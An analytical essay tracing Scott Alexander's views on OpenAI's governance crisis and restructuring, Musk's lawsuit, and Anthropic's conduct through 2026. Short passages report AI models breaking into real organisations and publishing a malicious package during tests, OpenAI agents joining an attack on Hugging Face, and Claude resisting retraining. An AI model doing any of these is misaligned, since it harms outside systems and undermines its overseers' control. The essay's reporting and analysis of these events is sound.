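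Alexander took up that question a few days later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). He gave a "very strong" pessimistic case, that nothing had changed except that AI companies now hated safety advocates, and could find only a weaker optimistic one. In the optimistic case, Altman might otherwise have taken over the board and turned OpenAI into an unrestrained for-profit company, but now there would be a new board with at least some members who cared about safety or the public good. Alexander guessed that the directors had been trying to achieve this, but he couldn't understand why they had put so little work into public relations and was "still curious for the full story".

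He therefore sympathised with what he took to be the board's aim, criticised its execution, and waited for more evidence about its reasons. Later evidence did little to change his view. After Toner's interview he was still confused about why the directors hadn't consulted a few people they trusted. When a book on the affair appeared in 2025, he joked that the real reason for the firing had turned out to be that Altman "wasn't consistently candid". He added that the board had relied heavily on Murati, who was playing both sides.

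His optimistic case has not held up well. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that by June 2024 the new directors were more business-minded and had stood by Altman through questions about his conflicts of interest. In January 2025 Alexander wrote that Altman had got rid of all the independent directors, except possibly D'Angelo, and "handpicked" their replacements. He no longer thought anyone on the board would stand up to Altman. This is harsher than his account from December 2023, when he called the new board's first three members "mutually agreeable" and imagined how they might divide the remaining seats between the factions.

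### Safety, candour or competence

Supporters of the firing could see it as a safety intervention that failed. Sutskever's remark to the staff and the directors' duty to the mission fit this reading. But WilmerHale's findings and the memo, which was about lying, count against it. Nobody has pointed to a dangerous model or a skipped test that made the board act that week.

It looks more like an ordinary dispute between a chief executive and directors who no longer believed him, but at OpenAI that was also a safety problem. Directors who have to judge whether a model is safe depend on the chief executive to tell them the truth about it. If they thought he was lying, they couldn't do that job, even if no particular model worried them.

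Others thought the affair proved that people who worry about AI shouldn't run companies. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* describes them as "policy-obsessed, panic-oriented, and fantasy-prone". Later testimony makes this hard to believe, because OpenAI's own chief scientist and chief technology officer apparently started the effort. The charge of incompetence is better founded, and some effective altruists made it themselves. A commenter on *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* called it "staggering incompetency" and guessed that the directors hadn't expected such an uproar and had then obeyed lawyers who told them to say nothing.

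More skilful directors might still have lost. Ord told DailyAI that the board had power on paper, but that much of the real power belonged to Altman, the employees and Microsoft. A board can use the threat of firing a chief executive only if the company would survive the firing. OpenAI's staff could leave together, and many had a financial reason to want the company to keep growing because they held the same capped units as investors. Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* quotes a warning that the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended". That seems right, and it applies to any board whose staff and investors can rebuild the company elsewhere.

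### May 2024

Six months after the firing, Sutskever resigned, as did Jan Leike, who had led the team working on how to align superintelligence, and several team members. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its compute. In November, Alexander had counted this promise among effective altruism's achievements, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Links for May 2024* (2024) he relayed a claim that the team never received even "a fraction of that amount". A team member told TechCrunch that the company often turned down its requests for compute, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. The promise was one of OpenAI's easiest to measure, and the company apparently broke it within a year.

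OpenAI had been restraining its employees with an exit agreement, which was behind the equity threats that Piper reported. People who left weren't even allowed to mention it. Kokotajlo, who had quit over the company's policies, refused to go along with the agreement, though he thought this would cost him 85% of his net worth. After Piper's story, OpenAI apologised and began to withdraw the exit policy, which impressed Alexander more than anything else in the affair. A former employee and a journalist had made OpenAI back down after its board had failed to.

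### Pricing the nonprofit

The caps and the charity's control both made OpenAI's stock less attractive. By late 2024 investors had put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the company change its structure. If it had not done so by October 2026, they could ask for their money back, according to *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*.

In March 2025 Alexander explained the plan, in which Altman would set up a new company, which Alexander calls "Altman Skulduggery, Inc.", to buy OpenAI from the nonprofit. The nonprofit would give up control of OpenAI and its claim to the profits above the caps in return for shares in the new company. Those shares would be worth something because the new company would own OpenAI.

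Alexander says this first struck him as a perpetual motion machine, and he uses made-up numbers to show why it isn't one. In his example, OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit and $100 billion without it. The new company offers the nonprofit 40% of its shares. Once the sale goes through, those shares are worth $40 billion, so the nonprofit gains $10 billion. The other owners get the remaining $60 billion for nothing.

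The example also shows that many different offers could be called "fair". Any offer above 30% of the shares would leave this nonprofit better off, and an equal split of the $70 billion gain would bring its total to $65 billion, or 65% of the shares. A tough independent board might have held out for 65%, but Alexander thought the directors would vote for whatever Altman proposed. The law still forbade them to sell a charity's assets for less than they were worth. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene, but Alexander expected them to do so only if the board lacked even a "fig leaf" of honesty.

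Altman had floated a price of $40 billion for control of OpenAI, when investors valued a restructured OpenAI at $157 billion. Musk offered $97.4 billion, and Alexander repeats a rumour that Musk did so mainly to make Altman's figure look dishonest. *Why did Elon Musk just offer to buy control of OpenAI* also estimates the price from what buyers usually pay for control, which is 20–30% of a company's value and sometimes as much as 70%. OpenAI was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $300 billion, so control might have been worth $60 billion to $210 billion.

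Alexander thought there might be no fair price for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. The nonprofit's purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and $40 billion for hospitals and schools, though welcome, wouldn't do that. If controlling OpenAI is the best way to pursue the mission, the directors shouldn't sell that control at any price.

A California legislator introduced a bill to ban OpenAI's conversion, backed by a group that Alexander assumed was either Musk or "our conspiracy". The legislature then replaced the bill's entire text with a measure about airplane loans.

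### How the restructuring ended

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. On 28 October OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, the same kind of company as Anthropic, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft received 27%, according to the blog post *Musk vs. OpenAI Ends on a Technicality* (2026).

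At a valuation of $500 billion, the nonprofit's 26% stake is worth $130 billion, more than three times the $40 billion Altman had floated. But $40 billion was about a quarter of OpenAI's earlier $157 billion valuation, so the nonprofit's share hardly changed, and it got more money mostly because OpenAI had become more valuable. The nonprofit also kept formal control, which the original plan would have taken away, and it will get an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

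For this it gave up the profits above the caps. Suppose investors and employees could have claimed $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps, and that OpenAI would have paid them first. That figure is invented, and the table ignores the extra shares:

| OpenAI's total profits | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
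| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, and much worse if OpenAI earns the enormous profits its founders had in mind when they capped investors' returns. Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thinks the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, which is true only if profits are likely to exceed the caps. Altman had argued that the caps mattered less than before because many companies would build AGI and none would earn such enormous profits. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* replies that investors would then have had no reason to want the caps gone. This is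 a good answer, although investors may also have disliked the caps because they made the security more complicated to sell.

It is harder to say how much the foundation's control restrains OpenAI. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) describes OpenAI as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder" and says that some safeguards exist but have serious gaps. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Zvi's essay thought Delaware's attorney general might have done a fairly good job by the standards of her office, but was more critical of the nonprofit's directors, saying they had more responsibility for the mission and had let a lot of bad behaviour pass. Any director who considers overruling Altman also has to take into account that most of the directors who fired him in 2023 lost their seats.

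### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI's founding promises were legally binding. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before a trial. Alexander relayed the view that the ruling was less of a defeat for Musk than it looked. The judge thought Musk had a strong case if he had standing, meaning that he had given his money for a restricted purpose. The podcaster Rob Wiblin put Musk's chance of winning at 45%.

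The trial began in late April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury thought he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Alexander's post doesn't discuss this time limit. It also puts Musk's donations at $44 million, while Ars Technica puts them at $38 million.

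The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so under their instructions they skipped the questions about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The case therefore didn't settle whether a charity can do what OpenAI did. Marcus, in *The AI trial of the century ends with a whimper*, thinks this is worse than a ruling in OpenAI's favor, because founders now know they can attract donors and idealistic staff with a nonprofit and convert it later if they manage the timing. He goes a little too far, since a donor who sued promptly could still get a ruling on the question. But few donors could afford a case like this, and those who can may be competitors, as Musk is.

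The case was still going on in October 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost so that he could appeal, but the judge hadn't granted one and he hadn't filed an appeal. Most of the remaining claims were about competition. Musk and his company xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging investors from funding them and by giving each other exclusive terms on technology and computing. The judge doubted these claims because competition in AI is fierce. OpenAI had countersued, and a court-appointed mediator was trying to settle everything at once.

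### The promises of 2023

Alexander had set a reminder to check in March 2024 whether OpenAI's written promises had led to anything. His May 2024 roundup of OpenAI news covers the compute promise and the exit agreements, but not the assist clause, outside audits or standards for stopping a training run.

OpenAI has never used the assist clause and still competes with every other leading lab. The clause applies when a careful project "comes close to building AGI before we do", so if OpenAI and Anthropic are level, as they roughly were in November 2026, OpenAI can avoid the obligation by saying that nobody is ahead of it. In December 2023 Alexander wrote that OpenAI had agreed to merge with any willing lab that was also close to superintelligence, but the charter mentions only assistance.

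OpenAI came closest to a merger during the crisis. Alexander had heard a rumour that the old board proposed merging with Anthropic, and said he might have tried this in the directors' place, since safety advocates generally want fewer leading labs. Sutskever's testimony later suggested there had been a brief discussion. He attributed the idea to Toner, who says this is false.

OpenAI has done more to keep its promise about outside audits. In 2023, Alexander guessed that the promise referred to the ARC team that tested GPT-4 and later became the independent group METR. By that November, he counted OpenAI's commitment to the team's tests as a success. Outside testing has since become normal, but OpenAI can release a model without waiting for a good result, as it did with Astra. Auditors who can't stop a release can still embarrass a company if it lets their findings become public.

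In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous they are. In that version, OpenAI said it would stop developing any model that remained at the highest level even with safeguards. This did respond to Alexander's request for firmer triggers. But Altman had called for public standards for AGI developers in general, and OpenAI can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, as it did in 2025 to account for less careful competitors. OpenAI did pause some training in 2026, but its own executives decided when to stop and restart.

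## Whether Anthropic has behaved differently

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they felt its leaders didn't take the dangers of AI seriously, so if any lab has stayed careful under commercial pressure, it should be theirs. The index entry *Anthropic* lists 46 Astral Codex Ten posts that mention the company between December 2021 and April 2026. Many are about its research, and most of the others are mainly about something else. Alexander therefore gives his opinion of Anthropic's conduct in scattered short remarks. These have become warmer overall, despite a sharp dip in early 2026.

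### A friendly lab that he expected to go wrong

In August 2022 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were among the labs that a shaming campaign would hurt most. He advised safety advocates to protect Anthropic, even though he expected it to let them down. He quoted its president's promise to keep "the culture and governance" for building AI responsibly as the company grew, but he wasn't very reassured. He wrote that well-informed people already disagreed about whether Anthropic had started building the Torment Nexus, a joking name for a technology that fiction had warned against creating.

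In March 2023, Scott Alexander named Anthropic on Astral Codex Ten among the companies that had matched OpenAI's language models within months. He was discussing whether OpenAI's lead had lasted, not judging Anthropic's character. But if, as he claimed, that research needlessly shortened the time left to prepare for advanced AI, Anthropic had contributed. He compared OpenAI to ExxonMobil and complained that it hadn't apologised, but didn't make the same complaint about Anthropic. A good defence of Anthropic is that it held Claude back while OpenAI released ChatGPT. Still, a rival that can quickly match the leader leaves the leader less room to slow down, even if the rival keeps its own model private for a while.

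His other remarks from 2023, reproduced in the index entry *Anthropic*, are more directly about the company. In May he wrote that he respected Anthropic for publishing the list of principles it trains Claude on, but he called some of them "dystopian-sounding and potentially really scary if scaled up". One required Claude to choose whichever answer had fewer microaggressions. He could accept an AI that somewhat avoided such things, but asking it for the least offensive answer possible seemed to him much more debatable.

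In August Alexander wrote that nobody had yet seen how safety-focused a company could be "while continuing to be an AI company", though Anthropic seemed to rank fairly high. Amazon invested a month later. Some advocates feared that Amazon would override Anthropic's safety culture, but Alexander guessed that Anthropic had bargained well enough to prevent this. A year earlier he had thought the company's decline was only a matter of time, so this was a small change of mind.

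In March, Alexander had treated Anthropic's ability to keep up with OpenAI as part of the problem. By November he was listing Anthropic's founding among effective altruism's achievements, and he noted that people widely considered it the only group with technology comparable to OpenAI's. He could have reconciled the two views by arguing that a race already under way is safer with a careful lab near the front, but he didn't do so there. Lifland, commenting on the list, put Anthropic among the items that might have done more harm than good.

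Alexander also said he couldn't tell whether Dario Amodei was an effective altruist. An EA Forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, gives some evidence that he was at least close to the movement. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income. He also shared a house with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, while Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers.

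### The responsible company

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their largest models for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic "dithered", in Alexander's word, then supported it after legislators took its comments into account. This is one of the few cases where OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same choice at the same time and chose differently. But Anthropic preferred milder rules, as it did again in 2026, when it showed Congress a weaker draft than the FRONTIER Act.

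Alexander was less sure about Anthropic's structure. In January 2025 he wrote that it had "some kind of confusing public benefit status" and that it was unclear whether this could bind the company. By March he had looked into it. Five directors run Anthropic. Investors pick two, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, picks the other three, which lets the Trust overrule everyone else. The founders filled the Trust with outsiders who seemed to care about humanity's long-term interests, and the trustees choose their own successors without asking investors.

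OpenAI's old board also had that kind of power on paper, but the staff revolt of 2023 defeated it, and Anthropic's staff and investors could defeat the Trust in the same way. The Trust's members at one point included the heads of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Clinton Health Access Initiative. They may be well suited to judge whether Anthropic is keeping to its mission, but that wouldn't stop several thousand shareholders and employees from leaving with Amodei.

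Alexander endorsed Anthropic most plainly in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute. He contrasted their call to shut AI development down with the incremental approach that he and most safety people preferred, which included "helping responsible companies like Anthropic stay in the race". His strategy had hardly changed since 2022, when he wanted to protect three friendly labs, but now he named only Anthropic. He had lost faith in OpenAI, and he no longer added that Anthropic would go the same way.

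### Why he became nervous

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, around the time Anthropic researchers released a paper known as "Hot Mess". Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* that Anthropic seemed to be distancing itself from the worry that AI might systematically seek power. Both publications treated AI disasters more like industrial accidents, in which a system goes wrong without trying to take over.

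He offered several explanations. Anthropic might honestly believe this because of evidence it hadn't published. It might be trying to look sane to a government that dismissed talk of doom, or compromising between pessimistic and optimistic factions on its staff. Or it might be "a newly-ultra-successful tech company learning to talk its book". He didn't choose among them, but he said the position didn't match what the smartest people he knew concluded from public evidence, and that it made him nervous.

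Alexander preferred Leike's version of the optimistic case. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, thinks researchers are aligning current models fairly well. If they become really confident in a model slightly weaker than superintelligence, they can run thousands of copies of it and get thousands of researcher-years of alignment work in a few months. Alexander called this the best hope. It works only if today's alignment is more than superficial, and if there is a "golden middle" where an AI is simple enough to align fully and clever enough to help align the next one.

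In the same post he criticised Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT. He thought the commercials were in bad taste and misrepresented what the advertisements would be like. Later that month he defended the company against the United States government.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. According to Alexander's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (Astral Codex Ten, 25 February 2026), the Pentagon originally agreed to follow the same usage policy as other customers. In January it asked to replace the policy with permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted a guarantee that this wouldn't include mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill with no human involved. The Pentagon refused and threatened consequences. Neither side had published the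 contract, so Alexander reconstructed these events from what both sides said.

Observers expected some mix of three consequences. The Pentagon could cancel the contract. It could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to do things for national defence. Or it could declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar companies that use Anthropic's products from doing business with the military. The government had used that label only for foreign firms it suspected of spying, such as Huawei. Alexander thought the label might kill Anthropic, because so many American companies do some military work. But he also cited a forecaster, Nuño Sempere, who suggested that it might cover only the military contracts themselves.

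Alexander sided with Anthropic, though he did not agree with it on everything. He expected autonomous weapons to come eventually and doubted that they would make things much worse. Surveillance worried him more, and he wanted the country to have a chance to think about it first. He was angriest about the supply chain threat, because it would let the government destroy any domestic company over a contract dispute without legal review. He also said he liked Anthropic in particular, because he considered it the most safety-conscious AI company and thought it would probably do much of the alignment research before superintelligence.

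#### His answers to the Pentagon's defenders

Some people on Twitter accused Anthropic of suddenly inventing conditions. Alexander replied that the conditions were in the original contract and that the Pentagon was the one trying to change it. Others said the military has a right to refuse a contract it doesn't like. He agreed, and said Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon leave the contract.

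A better objection was that an army at war can't let a supplier restrict what it does. Alexander called this a reasonable position, but thought it was a reason not to sign such a contract, rather than to sign one, demand changes afterwards, decline to use another vendor and threaten to ruin the company. He had heard that the Pentagon wanted to keep Claude because no other leading model was connected to its classified systems, and that connecting one would be annoying. He thought the Pentagon should "just do the annoying thing" and connect another model.

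Several defenders argued that Anthropic had a patriotic duty to help. Alexander answered that the social contract consists of the country's laws, which include freedom of contract and of conscience. He said that if the Pentagon found a law that compelled Anthropic, the company should obey it or accept the punishment. He would have been less upset if the government had used the Defense Production Act, because officials would have had to look authoritarian in public to force unwilling scientists to build a surveillance programme, and he thought that was how the system should work.

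The last argument was that "all lawful purposes" already excludes illegal surveillance. Alexander didn't trust this administration to follow the law, and he thought the work would be so secret that Anthropic could never mention an illegal order, let alone challenge one in court. He admitted in a footnote that this secrecy would also make it hard for Anthropic to enforce a contract. His best guess was that Anthropic would refuse the order and the Pentagon would struggle to sue over classified work.

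He also speculated about why Anthropic cared so much. Its staff had worked hard to make Claude good, and Claude resists retraining for evil purposes. He thought the staff could probably overcome that resistance, but compared the situation to a state demanding that parents beat a well-raised son until he becomes a killer.

#### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon has a better case than Alexander suggests, at least until the threats begin. Voters choose the government that commands the army, and Congress and the courts decide what it may do, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier adds its own limits, an officer planning a lawful operation has to understand a company's policy as well as the law, and the company might interpret that policy differently in the middle of a war. The problem was worse because the classified systems had no other leading model, so one firm's objection could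 leave the military with nothing comparable.

People who fear AI companies should find this argument at least partly persuasive. They believe AI could become powerful enough to overwhelm a government, and presumably they don't want its makers to hold a veto over the government in the meantime. Using such a veto to limit surveillance is appealing, but another company might use it to impose limits that are less appealing.

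There is some justification for the supply chain label, because a weapon that relies on a model is less dependable if the model resists certain uses and its maker reserves the right to object. But that only justifies keeping Claude out of weapons, not stopping a contractor's accountants from using it. And a government that thought Claude was a danger to its operations wouldn't have been fighting to keep it.

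### What the standoff says about Anthropic's sincerity

In a footnote, Alexander also considered why Anthropic had been playing down AI power-seeking and concentrating on smaller risks, such as AIs with accidentally bad personalities and people who misuse AI. He thought that either this was the company's honest opinion or it wanted an excuse to drop annoying safety work and make more money. Because the standoff showed that Anthropic cared about misuse even when this threatened its business, he inferred that the opinion was honest. He hoped the company would start worrying about power-seeking once there was more evidence for it.

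How much the standoff should change anyone's view of Anthropic depends on what an insincere company would have done. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Anthropic seemed equally likely beforehand to be sincere or making excuses. If a sincere company would have defied the Pentagon 60% of the time and an insincere one 30% of the time, the chance that Anthropic is sincere rises from 50% to 67%. But an insincere company would also have had reasons to refuse. Alexander noted that most other AI companies stood up for Anthropic, as did a large plurality of Trump voters, and Anthropic's researchers might have quit if it had given in. If those reasons would have led an insincere company to refuse 50% of the time, the chance that Anthropic is sincere rises only to about 55%.

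Refusing to build surveillance tools also differs from taking power-seeking seriously in what it puts at risk. The refusal meant risking a customer and, if the threats were serious, many others. Taking power-seeking seriously might mean slowing down Claude itself, which is the whole business. A company willing to lose customers on principle could still find reasons to keep improving its product. Its leaders wouldn't have to lie, because people easily come to believe what suits them. The standoff also doesn't rule out two of the explanations from Alexander's links post. A company with firm principles could still soften its language for politicians or to keep the peace among its staff.

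Alexander's hope for the future has held up better than the inference. In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons. Alexander had predicted that an honest company would respond to new evidence in roughly this way. But Amodei asked for everyone to slow down together, which is a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than slowing down alone.

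### OpenAI's replacement contract

On Friday 27 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours he and Altman announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI to take its place. Altman said he had received guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which was odd, because Hegseth had just refused to give them to Anthropic.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post from early March, examines how much protection those guarantees gave. The anonymous readers who wrote it say that none of them works for a major AI lab or for the department. They aren't lawyers, but they consulted an expert in national security law. They had only the public parts of the contract, and they concluded that these weren't enough to prevent either use.

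They argue that surveillance law has wide gaps. The government may not set out to collect Americans' communications in bulk. But if it taps an undersea cable to look for terrorists and happens to pick up data on millions of Americans, it may keep the data and later search it for particular people. It may also buy data from companies and analyse it as much as it likes, apart from some mobile phone location records. Until now cost has been the main protection, since no agency could pay enough people to read every message. AI could read them all, and they imagine it giving each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. They think this would be lawful and found nothing in OpenAI's contract to prevent it.

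In their view, the rules on autonomous weapons are weaker still. They know of no act of Congress specifically about such weapons, only a department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". The department can rewrite the directive at any time. They accept that some autonomous weapons are necessary but want people involved, partly because AI makes strange mistakes and partly because soldiers can refuse an order to shoot protesters.

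OpenAI published answers to questions like these, which Astral Codex Ten found misleading. OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws as they stood when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't matter. Astral Codex Ten replied that the first clause permits all lawful purposes without fixing a date, and its expert thought OpenAI's reading was highly unusual. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud and so couldn't power fully autonomous weapons. But an AI in the cloud can steer a drone, just as a pilot on another continent can.

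Astral Codex Ten acknowledged that OpenAI's limits might hold if the company may build technical safeguards that block some lawful uses, and an OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, suggested that it could. The blog found it strange that OpenAI hadn't emphasized this more, and wanted to see the clause. It also asked what would stop the Pentagon from demanding looser terms later, as the Pentagon had with Anthropic.

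The full contract could prove them wrong, but based on the information they had, OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had risked its business to refuse. This is the clearest difference in conduct between the two companies that Alexander's blog records.

### How the dispute turned out

Shortly before the designation, two prediction markets put its chances at 37% and 22%, according to Zvi's *AI #157*. Afterwards, a market that tracks Anthropic's expected value when it goes public fell 14%, from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Alexander wrote, "No effect!" (quoted in the index entry *Anthropic*). The dispute went to court, and Zvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* covers the March ruling.

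The Pentagon ended up doing roughly what Alexander had recommended, which was to drop Anthropic and hire OpenAI or Google. It also punished Anthropic, which Alexander had feared might destroy the company, but Anthropic went public that November.

### The pledge to pause

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the day before Alexander praised the company for having a spine. The policy sets out which safeguards Anthropic's models need as they grow more capable. In an earlier version, Anthropic had written that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, who understood this commitment to mean that Anthropic would stop building AI it couldn't control.

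Version 3.0 has no such promise. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) reports that a pause now requires Anthropic's own leaders to decide that two conditions both hold. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that one developer stopping to add safeguards while careless ones carry on "could result in a world that is less safe".

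An Anthropic employee who takes "significant responsibility" for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

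In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word. Some of them now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless, and he asked why another company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that his cynicism kept turning out to be right. In the comments on Zvi's piece, a reader willing to give Yudkowsky credit asked where he had called the policy empty in advance.

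Anthropic did leave itself room to change the policy, so "broke its word" is a bit strong. But a promise to stop matters most when rivals are racing ahead, because that is when stopping means falling behind. Withdrawing the promise at that point removes most of its value.

The condition about a lead makes this worse. Like the race argument, it relies on a careful lab having a lead that it can use to slow down. Leads now last only weeks, so Anthropic would hardly ever have to pause. OpenAI's rules had contained a similar exception since 2025, so by the spring of 2026 both companies had made their caution depend on how cautious other labs were.

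Readers of Slate Star Codex would recognize Anthropic's reasoning from *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander's best-known essay, which describes competitions in which everyone gives up something they value because anyone who keeps it will lose. Alexander was nevertheless gentle about the rewrite. In an open thread in March 2026, he announced a protest that would ask the labs to commit to a mutual pause, and noted that Anthropic had expressed interest but that its new policy "stops short of an explicit commitment". He was judging the policy by whether it promised to stop if everyone else does, and didn't mention there that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop alone. This fits his opinion in July that a single lab's pause would achieve very little, and anyone who shares that opinion should mind the rewrite less than Zvi did.

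### The breaches of July 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package in a public Python software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed badly configured tests, the earliest from April. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

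The models could reach real targets because of a configuration error, but that doesn't excuse Anthropic, which justifies building frontier models by arguing that it will study them more safely than others would. The company had been warning about dangerous models for years, and keeping a hacking test off the open internet is one of the more obvious precautions.

By the same standard, OpenAI did worse that month, since hundreds of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic reported its breaches itself, which counts in its favour, but not until two weeks after the Hugging Face news, when people were already asking every lab about its tests. Anthropic then stopped outside security tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, much as OpenAI did.

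### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

The charge that Anthropic made the race worse starts with work done before the company was founded. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, and several people who worked on that model left with him to start Anthropic. So when Alexander blamed OpenAI in 2023 for showing the world what large language models could do, part of the blame belonged to people who by then worked at Anthropic.

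Critics say Anthropic has behaved no differently. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety activist, argues that dozens of people make Anthropic's models more capable because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, though they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or DeepMind. "It is not net-positive," he writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. He accuses Anthropic of attracting idealistic staff with talk of safety, as OpenAI once did with its nonprofit, and of telling officials little about the danger of smarter-than-human AI. He grants that some of its safety researchers do very useful work.

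The record since 2023 gives him some support. In 2023 Anthropic argued that it only needed to stay close to the front, but in early 2024 one of its models overtook GPT-4, which had long been the top model. Its programming agent, Claude Code, which Alexander called exceptionally productive, presumably helps AI researchers at other companies too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

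Alexander answered a version of this charge in a 2026 argument on X with Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute. Bensinger had blamed effective altruists for supplying early money and talent to two of the leading labs. Alexander asked him to imagine that Anthropic had never existed and that safety-minded people had stayed away from the labs. He argued that the race would then be between OpenAI, Meta and xAI, with hardly any serious alignment research. Leike's team wouldn't have its large share of the world's computing power, and no head of a leading lab would be begging politicians to wake up. He added that Bensinger's own institute had introduced DeepMind's founders to their funders and helped interest Musk and Altman in AI.

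He accepted that the world would have gained a couple of years but called them pointless. He argued that the time that matters is between people recognizing the danger and the danger arriving, and that a slower race would have delayed both equally.

This is a bigger change of mind than anything Alexander has written about Anthropic itself. In 2023 he attacked OpenAI for "burning timeline", or using up the time left before AGI. If it doesn't matter that Anthropic uses up a couple of years, it didn't matter when OpenAI did either. Researchers who already understood the danger in 2021 could have used that time whether or not politicians were paying attention. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, June 2026) gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, and if it does come that soon, two more years would more than double the time left.
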